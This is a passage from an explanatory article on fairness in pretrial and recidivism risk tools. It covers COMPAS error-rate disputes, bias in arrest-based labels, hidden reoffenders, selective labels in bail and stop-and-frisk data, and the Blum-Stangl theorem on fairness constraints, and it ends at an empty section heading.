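Two groups with the same base rate can have different false positive rates even if a tool estimates everyone's risk accurately and applies the same cut-off to both. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 people and a base rate of 30%. In one, everyone has a 30% risk. In the other, half the people have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk. With a cut-off of 40%, the tool flags nobody in the first group, so its false positive rate there is zero. It flags 500 people in the second group, and 250 of them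 will not reoffend. Since 700 people in that group will not reoffend, the false positive rate is 36%.

Outcomes at the cut-off, or margin, show whether two groups face the same standard. Error rates average over everyone beyond the cut-off, including people far from it. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent crime, so risk estimates that match these records must have different distributions for the two groups, whichever features the model uses.

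In a 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors illustrate the problem with diabetes, a case that does not involve police records. In a national health survey, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had the disease. If doctors screen everyone with at least a 1.5% risk, they will screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, with false positive rates of 79% and 67%. Screening 75% of each group would require cut-offs of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a test they should have, and some white Americans would have one they do not need. The paper also proves that for almost every set of risk distributions, the policy with the best outcomes violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

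A group's false positive rate can also fall because its predictions got worse. In the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately degraded the predictions for Black defendants by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. With the cut-off at 25%, the two races' false positive rates became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random. Full equalized odds offers some protection, since such poor scores would also flag far fewer of the people who reoffend.

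Their other example is a prosecutor who starts charging many low-risk Black people with minor drug offenses. Adding 1,000 people to ProPublica's table who are neither flagged nor rearrested would cut the Black false positive rate from 45% to 29%. Nobody already in the table would be better off, and 1,000 more people would have been prosecuted.

These arguments show that unequal error rates do not prove a score is biased, but the Broward scores could still be biased. The argument about accurate scores assumes they are based on true risk, whereas the Broward estimates are based on arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves call this problem, label bias, perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field.

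### Whether unequal errors matter anyway

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the law professor Hellman (2020) accepts that unequal errors do not by themselves make a tool unfair, but argues that they still matter morally. The argument separates belief from action. Predictive parity concerns how much confidence a judge can place in a score, but fairness is usually about what the judge then does to people, and for that question it matters who bears the mistakes.

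Hellman prefers to measure the ratio of the number of false positives to the number of false negatives. In ProPublica's table, COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants and missed 532, a ratio of 1.5. For white defendants the ratio was 349 to 461, or 0.8. She treats such a difference as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice. That supports investigating the tool more strongly than it supports forcing the numbers to match. The equalized-odds adjustment would reverse the gap, to 0.9 for Black defendants and 1.5 for white defendants.

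Hardt and colleagues offer a different defense of equalized odds, based on incentives. When a score predicts poorly for some group, people in that group usually bear the burden of the uncertainty. Equalized odds shifts that burden to the decision-maker, who can reduce it by collecting better data. This works well for a bank, which loses profit until its predictions improve, but applies less easily to a court. In the Broward experiment, the burden of the constraints falls on low-risk people in jail and on victims of violent crime, none of whom can improve the model.

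In another reply, *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of algorithmic bias treat it as a departure from what is best for the decision-maker, and wants researchers to study how automated decisions affect people's welfare. The single cut-off in the 2017 experiment is best only if detaining any defendant does the same social harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that detention might do more social harm when the defendant is Black, which could justify separate cut-offs. On their formula, the 31% cut-off would be right for Black defendants if detaining them did 24% more harm than the level implied by the 25% cut-off, and the 17% cut-off would be right for white defendants if detaining them did 32% less. However, nobody derived these two cut-offs from evidence about such harm; they are the numbers that make the false positive rates match.

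### Race-specific cut-offs in American law

United States law may prevent courts from using these cut-offs. Post-processing makes the cut-off depend on the defendant's race, so two equally risky defendants can get different decisions because of their race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect this to trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that courts apply under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. The Supreme Court has since barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, in SFFA v. Harvard (2023). A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial tools to have equal error rates across groups, but that requirement never became law.

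Hellman believes that designers overestimate the legal barrier, although she wrote before the Harvard decision. She argues that some uses of racial classification do not amount to treating people differently by race, and so do not trigger strict scrutiny. She distinguishes separate thresholds from separate "tracks" within an algorithm, where race affects which features count. If unstable housing predicted reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants, a model could use it only for white defendants. Separate tracks would aim to make estimates more accurate for everyone, whereas separate thresholds apply different standards to people with the same estimate.

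A court can also reduce the harm from false positives without using race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting better data, raising the cut-off for everybody, or replacing jail with community supervision so that each mistake does less damage. For example, flagging only people with COMPAS scores of 8 or above shrinks the gap in false positive rates from 21 percentage points to about 11, though the ratio between the rates grows, and far fewer people of either race are wrongly flagged. However, the tool then misses more of the people who are later arrested again.

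## Arrest records: what the label measures

In the earlier example of two neighborhoods, a tool with equal true error rates looked unfair in the arrest records. The reverse can also happen. A tool can satisfy equalized odds in the records while its true error rates differ greatly between groups. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 500 of whom reoffend, and police arrest 300 of the reoffenders in group A and 450 in group B. A court requires a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, measured by arrests. Suppose also that, among reoffenders, being flagged is unrelated to being arrested, so the tool flags 70% of those who are arrested and 70% of those who are not.

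In group A, 700 people have no recorded reoffense, and the tool flags 210 of them. But 200 of the 700 did reoffend and were not arrested. The tool flags 140 of those 200, so the other 70 flags are for the 500 people who did not reoffend. In group B, 550 people have no recorded reoffense, and the tool flags 165 of them. Of the 550, 50 reoffended and were not arrested. The tool flags 35 of those 50, so the other 130 flags are for the 500 people who did not reoffend.

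| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded true positive rate | 70% | 70% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 30% | 30% |
| True false positive rate (flags among people who did not reoffend) | 14% | 26% |
| Flagged people with a recorded reoffense | 50% | 66% |
| Flagged people who did reoffend | 83% | 73% |

Among people who commit no new offense, those in group B are almost twice as likely to be flagged as those in group A, but the recorded error rates do not show this. Checking predictive parity would also mislead an auditor, because the arrest records make a flag look less reliable in group A than in group B, although it is actually more reliable.

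The size of the distortion depends on how many reoffenders each group has among its apparently clean records. If that share is ρ, then

true false positive rate = (recorded false positive rate − ρ × true positive rate) / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is 200/700, or 29%, in group A and 50/550, or 9%, in group B. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) give the formula in the appendix to *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. It requires every reoffender in a group to have the same chance of arrest, which they consider unrealistic, so their main analysis does not make that assumption.

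### Hidden reoffenders in Broward County

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova use the term "hidden recidivists" for people who reoffend without a new arrest. Because nobody can identify these people from a court file, the researchers assume a given number of them and examine how the fairness results would change.

The main model assumes that police never arrest someone who did not reoffend and that the records capture every Black defendant who reoffends. Its designers call both simplifying assumptions implausible. Under the second assumption, the number of hidden white reoffenders represents how much more white reoffending than Black reoffending goes unrecorded.

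Each hidden reoffender belongs in a different row of ProPublica's table. Say that h white defendants are hidden reoffenders, and that COMPAS flagged h₁ of them and did not flag the other h₀. The true figures for white defendants are then

- false positive rate = (349 − h₁) / (1,488 − h)
- false negative rate = (461 + h₀) / (966 + h)
- share of flagged people who reoffended = (505 + h₁) / 854

The value of h₁ is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and h. These limits give the lowest and highest possible values for each figure.

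The paper applies this to the COMPAS dispute to test whether the disparities would disappear if Black and white defendants actually reoffended at the same rate. The recorded base rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so 12% of all white defendants, or about 295 people, would have to have reoffended without being arrested. They would make up a little under a quarter of all white reoffenders, including those not arrested. The last column below shows the result if COMPAS flagged these hidden reoffenders as often as it flagged arrested white reoffenders.

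| | Black, recorded | White, recorded | White, possible range with 295 hidden | White, hidden flagged at the usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 5% to 29% | 16% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 37% to 60% | 48% |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% | 59% to 94% | 77% |

Neither gap in error rates can close. The false positive rate for white defendants can be at most 29%, compared with 45% for Black defendants, and their false negative rate must be at least 37%, compared with 28%. The gap in false positive rates would shrink only if COMPAS had flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden white reoffenders, and the gap in false negative rates would shrink only if it had flagged more than 52% of them. Both cannot be true, so at least one gap must be wider than the one calculated from arrest records. In the last column, the gap in false positive rates grows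 from 21 percentage points to more than 28.

Measured by arrests, the difference in base rates accounts for about three quarters of the gap in false positive rates. If true reoffending were equal, it would account for none of the gap, and the gap would be larger. This undercuts a common reading of the impossibility theorems, that unequal error rates are just a by-product of unequal base rates. However, the paper assumes equal reoffending and offers no evidence for it. The result also depends on arrest records capturing every Black defendant who reoffended. If both groups include people who reoffended without being arrested, the gap could grow or shrink, depending on how many each group has and how many of them the tool flagged.

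Northpointe's defense is even more sensitive to hidden reoffenders than ProPublica's charge. In the last column, 77% of flagged white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants, so predictive parity fails by 14 points. Calibration can fail with far fewer hidden reoffenders. A standard statistical test finds no racial difference in COMPAS's calibration (p = 0.49), but 20 hidden white reoffenders would be enough to change that result if they all had a score of 8. If at most 10% of the white reoffenders at any score were hidden, 30 would be needed. These are worst cases, and in simulations, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova found that hidden reoffenders are usually spread across the range of scores.

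Statisticians can estimate the number of hidden reoffenders from the records alone. One method assumes that some people in the file were certain to reoffend, so if the highest estimated risk of arrest is 85%, police must miss 15% of reoffenders. Applied to the COMPAS data, this method put the missed share at 12% to 18% for white defendants and 7% to 12% for Black defendants, depending on the model. A second method, which assumes that the features separate reoffenders from everyone else perfectly, gave about 55% for white defendants and 43% for Black defendants. The researchers put little trust in either set of estimates. A model that cannot tell who will reoffend never gives anyone a risk near 100%, so both methods may count weak prediction as reoffenders missed by police.

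One result in the paper's supplement favors fairness constraints. The researchers compared two constrained models with an unconstrained model and with COMPAS at a stricter cut-off, setting all four to flag about 30% of defendants. For the unconstrained pair, no pattern of hidden white reoffending up to 20 points could make the true error rates equal. For the constrained pair, some patterns could. With 12 points hidden, one constrained model came close to equal rates if it had flagged a third of the hidden reoffenders. So a constraint that uses faulty labels can still bring the true error rates closer together, although whether it does so here depends on facts missing from the file. (The next section covers a theorem about when a constraint can undo label errors reliably.)

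### A gap in Pennsylvania that could be an artifact

The same method can also make an apparent bias disappear. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing reported that the risk tool it had built seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The three statisticians did not have that tool, so they built a similar one from the commission's records of everyone sentenced in the state's criminal courts from 2004 to 2006, and tested it on 55,031 people not in its training data. It had the same problem, since white offenders had fewer new arrests than Black offenders with the same score, and the difference was far too large to be chance.

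The labels suggest that the tool overestimates white offenders' risk relative to Black offenders' risk. An agency that trusted them would lower white offenders' scores relative to Black offenders' scores, which would widen the racial gap in how courts treat people. But the tool would be calibrated by race if 1,001 more white offenders had reoffended without being recorded and were spread across the scores in the right way. The file records 13,552 white reoffenders, so police would need to have missed only 6.9% of white reoffenders beyond whatever share of Black reoffenders they missed. If police missed many more, the tool could be underestimating white risk.

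The calculation shows that a modest difference in the chance of arrest is enough to reverse the correction an agency ought to make. It does not establish that the tool is fair, because nobody knows whether police in Pennsylvania missed 1,001 such people. To choose the right correction, an agency would need to know how large the differences in the chance of arrest actually are and which group they favor.

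### Arrests for violent crime

Many researchers try to avoid label bias by using arrests for violent crime. Police have less discretion over robbery than over marijuana possession, and victims often see the offender, so researchers can check arrests against victims' reports.

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one victim and one offender, each of whom was Black or white. The arrest rate was 42% for incidents with Black offenders and 56% for those with white offenders. If police were quicker to arrest Black offenders, the rate for Black offenders should have been higher.

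These figures leave out crimes that nobody reported. A follow-up paper, *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023), accounts for them using the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a sample of Americans about crimes they have suffered and whether the police found out. It uses the survey to estimate how likely a victim is to report each kind of incident, then applies those probabilities to police records from 2006 to 2015. Police learn of about half of violent crimes, and roughly one in five leads to an arrest. The table gives the 2021 results for crimes known to police and the 2023 estimates for all crimes.

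| Share of crimes ending in arrest | Known to police, white offender | Known to police, Black offender | All crimes, white offender | All crimes, Black offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | not estimated | not estimated |
| Rape (all sex offenses in the last two columns) | 27% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 17% | 9% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 34% | 25% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 22% | 18% |

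For all violent crimes, the 2023 estimate is 21% for white offenders and 17% for Black offenders, but the margins of error are wide enough that the two could be equal. After the researchers adjusted for details of the crime, such as injuries and whether the victim knew the offender, the gap remained for robbery and nearly disappeared for the other crimes.

Much of the raw gap comes from where the crimes took place. In Tennessee, the arrest rate for simple assault was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders than for Black offenders. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26% of cases, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's incidents with Black offenders and 5% of those with white offenders. Within each city, arrest rates were similar for the two races. Michigan has the same pattern, with Detroit in place of Memphis. Across the 16 states, police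 agencies with a larger share of Black offenders tended to make fewer arrests per crime.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues discuss two possible reasons for a low arrest rate for Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, at least for offenses less serious than murder and rape. Or residents who distrust the police, often after years of heavy-handed enforcement, may be less willing to help with an investigation. If either is right, the low arrest rate does not indicate lenient treatment, since most of these offenders' victims are also Black and their cases go unsolved. Agencies may also record crimes differently, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

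The more detailed racial comparisons are uncertain. In the 2021 analysis, white offenders were more likely to be arrested mainly when the victim was white, but in the 2023 analysis of assaults, they were more likely to be arrested mainly when the victim was Black. Both teams warn that their regression models fit too poorly for a single number to represent the effect of race. The records also classify most Hispanic people as white.

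*Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021), a Bureau of Justice Statistics report that counts Hispanic people separately, compares victims' descriptions of violent offenders with arrests nationwide. Black people were 29% of the offenders whom victims described, 35% of those in incidents that reached the police and 33% of the people arrested. The corresponding figures for white people were 52%, 48% and 46%. For serious violence, which leaves out simple assault, neither group's share of arrests differed significantly from its share of offenders. Hispanic people were 14% of violent offenders and 18% of arrestees, although victims may not always recognize an offender as Hispanic. If that difference is real, it could explain part of the high "white" arrest rates in the other two studies.

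Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, and that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested. These claims are too strong for violent crime, because the victim survey does not depend on arrests. In 2018, Black people were 29% of the offenders described in the survey and 13% of the population. The survey has errors, since it relies on victims' impressions, and it does not show what causes the difference, which may come from the unequal conditions described earlier. But the survey data make it hard to attribute the whole gap in violent arrests to the police.

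### What uneven arrest rates do to a risk score

Arrest can be an inaccurate label for individuals even when the totals match. Suppose two men, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 40% chance of committing one new assault. At the arrest rates above, their chances of a new arrest for assault are about 10% and 22%. A tool trained on pooled Tennessee records would underestimate the risk posed by people with features common in Memphis. Nearly nine in ten people whom victims or police identified as assault offenders in Memphis were Black, so this label bias would make Black defendants look less dangerous.

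A single arrest during the follow-up period counts as reoffending, and frequent offenders have many chances to be arrested. If each offense carries a 21% chance of arrest for one man and 17% for another, and the chances are independent, then after five offenses the probability of at least one arrest is 69% for the first man and 61% for the second. The relative gap falls from about 24% for a single offense to about 14%. To correct the label, an analyst would need to know how often people offend as well as how often police solve crimes, but police incident records do not track offenders over time. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues conclude that these records alone are not enough to correct a risk tool's training data.

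The type of offense causes a similar distortion. Police make an arrest in about one in twenty sex offenses and one in three aggravated assaults. A person likely to commit a sex offense will therefore have a lower recorded risk than someone equally likely to commit an aggravated assault. A judge could release him based on a score that reflects how hard such crimes are to solve. Prior arrests, one of the main features in most tools, are distorted in the same way as the label.

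### Drug arrests

Police usually discover drug offenses by looking for them, because there is seldom a victim to report them. The number of drug arrests therefore depends heavily on where officers patrol and whom they stop. Victim surveys also miss most of these offenses, so researchers use surveys that ask people about their own drug use.

In *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) used the National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many days a year Black and white residents of each of about 2,080 counties used marijuana, given their age, sex and poverty level. They then divided the number of marijuana incidents in police records by that estimate. The resulting enforcement rate for 2017 to 2019 was more than twice as high for Black people as for white people in about 70% of counties.

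Part of the difference comes from how people buy the drug. Among men aged 18 to 25 living above the poverty line, 35% of Black users and 20% of white users had last bought marijuana in a public place, where police are more likely to notice. Counting days of buying in public instead of days of use reduced the number of counties with a ratio above two from 1,494 to 574, which is still more than a quarter of the counties studied. This adjustment may remove too much of the difference, because someone who buys on the street for lack of a private place has committed the same offense as someone who buys in a friend's living room, and a label meant to record offenses should be the same for both.

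Research on other drugs shows a similar pattern. Rouhani, Luo and colleagues (2024) report in *Epidemiology of drug arrests in the United States* that Black respondents to the national drug survey had the lowest rates of illegal drug use and drug selling from 2015 to 2019. After statistical adjustment, being Black was still associated with nearly double the odds of a drug arrest (odds ratio 1.92, 95% confidence interval 1.30 to 2.84). The result would be misleading if Black respondents underreported their drug use much more than others did.

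The trend over time depends on the measure. Nationally, Black adults' share of drug arrests fell from 35% in 2009 to 27% in 2019, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts, though they were 12% of the adult population. Over roughly the same decade, Butcher's team found that the racial gap in marijuana enforcement grew in most counties, and grew most in states that legalized the drug. In New York City, where felony drug arrests have declined, the arrest rate for Black residents went from seven times the white rate in 2010 to more than 11 times in 2023, according to Davis Vanguard's *New York Cuts Drug Arrests, but Racial Inequities Remain* (2026). The New York figures do not adjust for drug use or selling, so they cannot show how much of the gap is label bias. They do suggest that reducing arrests will not necessarily make the remaining arrests a better measure of behavior.

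Label bias can therefore run in opposite directions within one criminal record. Black people resemble group B in the opening example for marijuana, because their offenses are more likely to be recorded, but they resemble group A for robbery in the 16 states. If a court equalized the recorded false positive rates of a tool that predicts drug arrests, the tool would probably falsely flag Black defendants more often than white defendants. The same constraint on a tool that predicts robbery arrests could do the reverse. A label such as "any new arrest", which PATTERN and ProPublica's main analysis both use with minor exceptions, mixes the two kinds of error in proportions that vary from place to place. This is a reason to predict a narrower outcome, as some tools in a later section do, but even arrests for violent crime understate reoffending much more in some cities than in others.

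### People without an outcome

Labels can be missing as well as wrong. Defendants whom a judge held until trial, for example, have no label, which is known as the selective labels problem. Lenders have the same problem, since they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Kallus and Zhou (2018) proved in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that, under certain conditions, a rule that satisfies equal opportunity among the observed people will violate it in the whole population and will disadvantage the group that past decision-makers treated more harshly.

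Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white bail defendants would not reoffend if released. In each group, half have a low risk score and half have a medium one. Judges have released all the white defendants and all the low-risk Black defendants, but only 125 of the 500 medium-risk Black defendants. A new tool flags everyone with a medium score, so its false positive rate across all these defendants is 50% for both races. Among those released, however, the rate is 50% for white defendants (500 of 1,000) and 20% for Black defendants (125 of 625), so the tool appears unfair to white defendants.

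An analyst could equalize the recorded rates at 20% by flagging only 40% of medium-risk white defendants, chosen at random. When the court applies this rule to everyone, it flags 200 of the 1,000 white defendants and 500 of the 1,000 Black defendants. The tool treated the two races equally before the constraint, and the constraint made it two and a half times as likely to flag a Black defendant who would not reoffend. The judges' strictness caused this indirectly, because they released few Black defendants with medium scores, which made the Black defendants in the data look unusually safe.

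Kallus and Zhou call the judges' behavior "disparate benefit of the doubt". Their proof covers cases where the observed members of one group look safer than the whole group, while those of the other group look riskier. It also covers milder cases, where both groups' observed members are skewed in the same direction but one group's much more than the other's. A similar problem affects the true positive rate when officials scrutinize the guilty members of one group less closely.

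### The stop-and-frisk experiment

To test this on real data, Kallus and Zhou used records from the New York police's stop, question and frisk program, in which officers stopped people on the street and often searched them for weapons. The records leave out the far larger number of people whom officers did not stop, and the stops were concentrated in certain precincts.

The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict whether a search of someone suspected of carrying a weapon would find one. Its features included the precinct, the person's sex and 30 possible reasons for suspicion. They imagined that police would use the model to choose whom to stop. They adjusted it with Hardt and colleagues' method to satisfy first equal opportunity and then equalized odds among the people in the stop records. They then estimated how each version would perform on the city's population, using census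 data on the racial makeup of each precinct.

| Innocent people wrongly targeted | Equal opportunity, stop records | Equal opportunity, whole city | Equalized odds, stop records | Equalized odds, whole city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |

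The constraint holds perfectly in the stop records, but in the city, under the equal opportunity rule, an innocent white Hispanic person would be almost twice as likely to be stopped as an innocent non-Hispanic white person. Equalized odds narrows the differences between groups but does not remove them, and it raises the rate of wrongful stops for every group. It misses 20% of weapon carriers in every group in the stop records, but in the city it would miss 22% of white carriers and 15% of Black carriers.

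Label bias cannot easily explain this result, because a search usually shows whether someone has a weapon. The problem is who is in the data. But the citywide figures are estimates that depend on a strong assumption. Kallus and Zhou assume that, among people of the same race in the same precinct, those who were stopped and those who weren't would give officers the same reasons for suspicion. Officers presumably stop people who look more suspicious than their neighbors, so the percentages are best read as an illustration of how far a constraint met in the stop data can be from holding citywide, not as a measurement of what would have happened in New York.

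### Weighting the people who were released

If some of the observed people resemble the missing ones, an analyst can correct the data by giving them more weight. In the bail example, judges released 125, or one in four, of the medium-risk Black defendants who would not reoffend. If each of them counts four times, the false positive rate for Black defendants becomes 500 out of 1,000, the correct 50%. The analyst would then see that the original tool already had equal false positive rates and needed no adjustment. Kallus and Zhou show that this works in general if the weights reflect how likely each kind of person was to enter the data.

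Weighting is more feasible for courts than for police departments because jails keep a file on each defendant they hold. The analyst therefore knows the age, charge and record of the people without outcomes, whereas nobody keeps a file on pedestrians whom officers did not stop. But weighting works only if the file contains everything that both influenced the judge and predicts reoffending. If judges detained people who made threats in the courtroom, and the file does not mention threats, the released defendants will be safer than detained defendants with identical files, and weighting cannot correct for that. Weighting also fails for any kind of defendant whom judges never released, because there are no outcomes for that kind of defendant to count more heavily.

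A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have held, so the lenient judge's cases supply outcomes that are missing from the strict judge's. As Kallus and Zhou note, Lakkaraju and colleagues used these differences between judges in a 2017 paper on pretrial release. That paper did not examine whether the resulting decisions would be fair to different groups.

Even a perfectly weighted sample uses arrests as its label. If police arrest 60% of released reoffenders in one group and 90% in another, weighting each released person correctly will reproduce those percentages for the whole population, and the false positive rates will be off by as much as they were for groups A and B.

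## Fairness constraints as a repair for biased labels

A fairness constraint measured on faulty labels can still lead to better decisions. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under certain kinds of label error, the most accurate classifier satisfying equal opportunity on the faulty records is also the most accurate for the true outcomes. The analyst does not need to know which labels are wrong, or how many. This is the strongest argument that constraints can repair mismeasured outcomes.

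A constraint normally reduces accuracy because it rules out some of the models a learner could choose. But if the labels are wrong, the model that fits them best may be a bad one, and a constraint that happens to exclude it will help.

### The theorem

Blum and Stangl write about decisions such as hiring, where the "positive" label is the favorable one, "qualified". Group A is advantaged and group B is disadvantaged. The theorem assumes the following:

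- **Equal base rates.** The best possible classifier accepts the same share of each group and is wrong for the same share of each group, η, which is below one half. Its errors fall at random. It follows that the groups have equal true base rates.
- **Accurate labels in group A.**
- **One-sided errors in group B.** The records list each qualified member of group B as unqualified with the same probability, ν, whatever that person's features. They never list an unqualified member as qualified.
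- **Missing records at random.** Some of group B may be absent from the data. A share β₊ of its qualified members and a share β₋ of its unqualified members remain.
- **A flexible learner.** The learner can use a different rule for each group and has unlimited data.

If r is group B's share of the population, two inequalities must also hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

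The first condition means that rejecting everybody in both groups would produce more recorded errors than the best classifier does, and the second means the same for accepting everybody. Both are easiest to meet when group B is small and outcomes are easy to predict. If group B is at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time, both hold for any amount of mislabeling short of total.

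Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that the two inequalities together are necessary as well as sufficient for the constraint to recover the best classifier. They also showed that the inequalities remain sufficient when the chance of a prediction error varies from person to person, as long as that chance stays under a ceiling below one half and the base rates remain equal.

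### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs, and 30% of them belong to group B. The best classifier accepts the half of each group with strong applications and is wrong 20% of the time. The labels come from a recruiter who wrongly recorded 45% of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified. No records are missing.

| | Group A, strong | Group A, weak | Group B, strong | Group B, weak |
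|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,500 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Qualified | 2,800 | 700 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Recorded as qualified | 2,800 | 700 | 660 | 165 |

The records list only 44% of group B's strong applicants as qualified. A learner that minimizes errors against these records will therefore reject every applicant from group B, strong or weak.

With r = 0.3, η = 0.2, ν = 0.45 and both β's equal to 1, the left sides of the inequalities are 0.384 and 0.654. Both are positive, so the constraint should work.

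| Rule | Equal opportunity in the records? | Recorded errors | True errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept strong applicants in A, nobody in B | No | 2,225 | 2,900 |
| Accept strong applicants in both groups | Yes | 2,405 | 2,000 |
| Accept nobody | Yes | 4,325 | 5,000 |
| Accept everybody | Yes | 5,675 | 5,000 |

The unconstrained learner chooses the first rule, which accepts 80% of the recorded-qualified applicants in group A and none in group B. Equal opportunity excludes this rule because the two rates differ. To keep rejecting all of group B, the learner would also have to reject all of group A, which would add many recorded errors because group A's labels are accurate. It therefore accepts the strong applicants in both groups. Compared with the first rule, this adds 180 recorded errors and removes 900 true errors.

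The learner could also choose an intermediate rule, such as accepting nine tenths of the strong applicants in each group. Blum and Stangl proved that this never helps, because the number of recorded errors changes linearly between the second rule and either of the last two, so it is lowest at one of those rules.

The constraint makes a difference only when the mislabeling is severe, which in this example means that the recruiter mislabeled at least 37.5% of group B's qualified applicants. At 30%, the records would still list 56% of the group's strong applicants as qualified, so the unconstrained learner would already accept them.

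The constraint also corrects only the decision. Group B's recorded base rate is still 27.5%, although the true rate is 50%. A score fitted to these records would still put a strong group B applicant's chance of being qualified at 44%, when the true chance is 80%. The theorem does not correct this estimate, which is a serious limitation for courts because judges usually see a score.

### Why the constrained rate survives

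The constraint works because mislabeling does not change the rate that the constraint equalizes. Of the 1,500 qualified applicants in group B, 1,200 have strong applications, or 80%. Of the 825 recorded as qualified, 660 have strong applications, which is also 80%. The recruiter's mistakes reduced both counts by 45%, so the ratio stayed the same.

The best classifier accepts 20% of unqualified applicants in each group, but in group B's records this false positive rate appears to be 39% (840 of 2,175), because the mislabeled applicants count as unqualified and most of them have strong applications. Equalized odds would therefore rule out the best classifier.

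Demographic parity works in this example because the best classifier accepts half of each group. Sharma and Deshpande's separate conditions for demographic parity also hold here. But the criterion fails when records are missing. In an example from Blum and Stangl, the labels are accurate and the best classifier accepts half of each group, but half of group B's qualified members are missing from the data. The same classifier then accepts only a third of the group B members who remain. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, found that equal true positive rates and demographic parity still work when a past decision-maker failed to recognize qualified members of the disadvantaged group, but that equal false positive rates and equalized odds do not.

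An analyst who is confident that the base rates are equal could also reweight the data. Counting each of group B's 825 recorded-qualified applicants 2.64 times would raise the group's recorded base rate to 50%, and an unconstrained learner would then accept the strong applicants. Equal opportunity is more robust when some labels are wrong and some records are also missing. Suppose a quarter of group B is qualified, the recruiter labels half of those qualified members as unqualified, and two thirds of the truly unqualified members are missing from the data. The recorded base rate is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing.

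This depends on the errors being random within group B. If the recruiter had mislabeled 50% of the qualified strong applicants and 25% of the qualified weak ones, the average mislabeling rate would still be 45%. But the true positive rate in the records would be 73% (600 of 825) instead of 80%, and the best classifier would appear to violate equal opportunity.

### Wrongful arrests and undetected offenses

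Applying the theorem to recidivism requires deciding which outcome is "positive". In the theorem, the positive label is the one that is sometimes lost in the records, so the choice depends on what kind of mistake police make.

| | Wrongful arrests | Undetected offenses |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the records | People who did not reoffend have a new arrest | People who reoffended have no new arrest |
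| "Positive" label in the theorem | No new offense | New offense |
| Unconstrained learner's mistake | Flags too many people in the affected group | Flags too few people in the affected group |
| Rate that survives | False positive rate | True positive rate |
| Constraint to use | Equal false positive rates | Equal true positive rates |

If the only errors are wrongful arrests, everyone without a new arrest stayed free of new offenses, so the share of them whom the tool flagged is a fair estimate of the actual false positive rate. If the only errors are undetected offenses, everyone with a new arrest did reoffend, so the measured true positive rate is the reliable one, as in the earlier example of groups A and B. If police make both kinds of mistake in the same group, neither rate is reliable.

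Undetected offenses are probably the larger problem, since only about one in five violent crimes leads to an arrest. This favors requiring equal true positive rates rather than the equal false positive rates that the COMPAS dispute made prominent. But undetected offenses occur in every group, and the theorem applies only if one group's labels are accurate. Suppose the best rule flags people with an 80% chance of reoffending, and police catch half of all reoffenders in both groups. Only 40% of the people that rule flags will be rearrested, so a learner that minimizes recorded errors will flag nobody in either group. This satisfies the constraint because both true positive rates are zero.

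When the bias comes from wrongful arrests, the constraint may help only in a narrow range of cases. Of the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's file, 60% were Black, and COMPAS was wrong about 35% of the time. If the best classifier were no more accurate than COMPAS, and all the theorem's other assumptions held, an unconstrained learner would still find that classifier unless police had wrongly arrested at least 23% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend. If police had wrongly arrested more than about 38% of them, the first inequality would fail, and the constrained learner would flag everybody of both races.

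### When true base rates differ

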